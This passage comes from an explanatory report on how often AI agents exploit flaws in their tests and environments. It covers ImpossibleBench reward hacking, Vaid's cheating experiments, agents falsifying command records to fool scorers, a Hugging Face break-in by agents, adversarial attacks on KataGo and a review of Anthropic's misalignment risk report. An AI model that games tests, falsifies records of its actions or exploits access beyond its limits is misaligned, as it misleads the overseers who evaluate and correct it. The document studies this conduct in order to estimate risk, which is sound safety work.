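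Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is a poor estimate of how often Claude exploits such a mistake. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or 2 percent. In most of the others, Claude probably had no opportunity to break into a real system. Counting them lowers the rate without making Claude any safer, just as adding obscure flaws to the software register lowers the share that is exploited.

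Even a careful search can miss things. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyze the Hugging Face transcripts, and relied on AI assistants that they described as often unreliable. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer, but better ones would have been harder to find.

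### The flaw in KataGo

An AI can also have a serious flaw that nobody exploits until someone searches for it. The attack on KataGo described in the last section used such a flaw. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that the attacker didn't play Go well by normal standards. It won by leading KataGo into serious blunders that ordinary play had not exposed.

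Suppose KataGo had played 100,000 ordinary games without once losing this way. When something never happens in n independent trials, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. KataGo would therefore probably lose this way in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 games against ordinary opponents, but the trained attacker would still win about 97 of its first 100 games.

KataGo had been protected from the attack because nobody had looked in the right place. Once someone found it, human experts learned to use it without help from a computer and consistently beat superhuman Go programs.

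Defenders then trained KataGo on games against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. A later attack still won most of its games when KataGo looked far ahead. The defenders knew about the flaw, had full control of the program and were working on a game with fixed rules. Their difficulty suggests that flaws may be even harder to fix in systems without these advantages, though it doesn't show that KataGo's flaw is impossible to fix.

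### Opportunities and flaws

| Case | Flaw | Who could exploit it | Opportunities | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Tests that contradict the task | GPT-5 | One set of impossible coding tasks | 54% |
| Vaid, working alone | A test with a wrong answer | gpt-5.6-luna | 60 agents | 7% |
| Vaid, after an accepted cheat | A test with a wrong answer | gpt-5.6-luna | Agents in teams of 4 and 16 | 94% |
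| Vaid, after an accepted cheat | A test with a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 agents | 0% |
| Vaid, after a reviewer's verdict | A test with a wrong answer | gpt-5.6-luna | 172 agents | 34% |
| Wijk and colleagues | Weak isolation between agents, and weaknesses at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | 533 agents already on the message board | Over 90% |
| Anthropic | Accidental internet access | Claude models | About 141,000 transcripts | 3 incidents |
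| Wang and colleagues | A blind spot in KataGo's play | An AI trained to attack it | Games against KataGo | Over 97% |

Most of these rates measure how often an AI exploited a flaw when it had the chance. The software exploitation rate measures the share of flaws that anyone has exploited, so a flaw counts even if only one attacker exploited it.

The rate per flaw can be much higher than the rate per opportunity. Suppose that each agent has a 7 percent chance of cheating on a faulty test, independently of the others. If six agents get the same test, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93⁶, or 35 percent. If 100 agents get it, the chance is 99.9 percent. Almost every faulty test would then count as exploited, even though 93 percent of the agents did not cheat. Companies run the same model many thousands of times, so for flaws that many copies encounter, the rate per flaw could be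 close to 100 percent even when the rate per opportunity is low.

If the 5 percent figure for software were measured per opportunity, counting every criminal who could have used a flaw and didn't as a missed opportunity, it would shrink to a tiny fraction of a percent. Comparing it with GPT-5's 54 percent therefore understates the difference between the two sets of results.

However, attackers ignore many software flaws because they have an easier way in, and the tests leave out this reason, which is one of the main ones. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by exploiting the flaw. Most real programming tasks have an honest solution, and an agent that finds it has no need to cheat. The 54 percent is a reasonable estimate of how often GPT-5 cheated when it had no other way to pass, but it probably overstates how often the model would cheat in ordinary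 work.

The stakes also differ, since writing a special rule for one test is a minor offense, and a model that does it half the time might still refuse to disable a safety control. The Hugging Face attack shows that some agents will go much further for a score, but it is a single incident, and the main model was an unusually persistent one that OpenAI used internally.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

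Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It first claimed that the models probably lacked strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harmful things without being noticed. It also claimed that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

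In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but gave more weight to the models' limited capabilities than to their alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed opinion about Anthropic's evidence rather than a separate test of the models.

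If they are right, the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence of what more capable models would do. In the last section's formula, q was the chance that an AI has a motive to break its limits, and a and b were the chances of exploitation with and without that motive. Weak models are unlikely to exploit flaws even with a motive, so their a is low. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both with b at 1 percent, but one company's training is much more likely to produce a motive.

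| | Chance of a motive (q) | Chance of exploitation with weak models (a = 2%) | Chance of exploitation with strong models (a = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Company B | 30% | 1.3% | 27.7% |

The two companies have almost the same record while their models are weak, but Company B faces nearly 15 times the risk once the models are strong, even if its training hasn't changed. Models can go from weak to strong quickly, as happened on the UK institute's test network between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and behavior will change suddenly as models grow.

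Tests in which the AI could easily cheat give better evidence about motive. Claude Opus 5.5 had a working cheat available 84 times and never used it, which is hard to explain by lack of ability. By the 3/n rule, its true rate of cheating in that situation is probably below about 4 percent. That estimate covers only one kind of minor cheating, though, and Claude might behave differently when more is at stake or when it has no reason to suspect a test.
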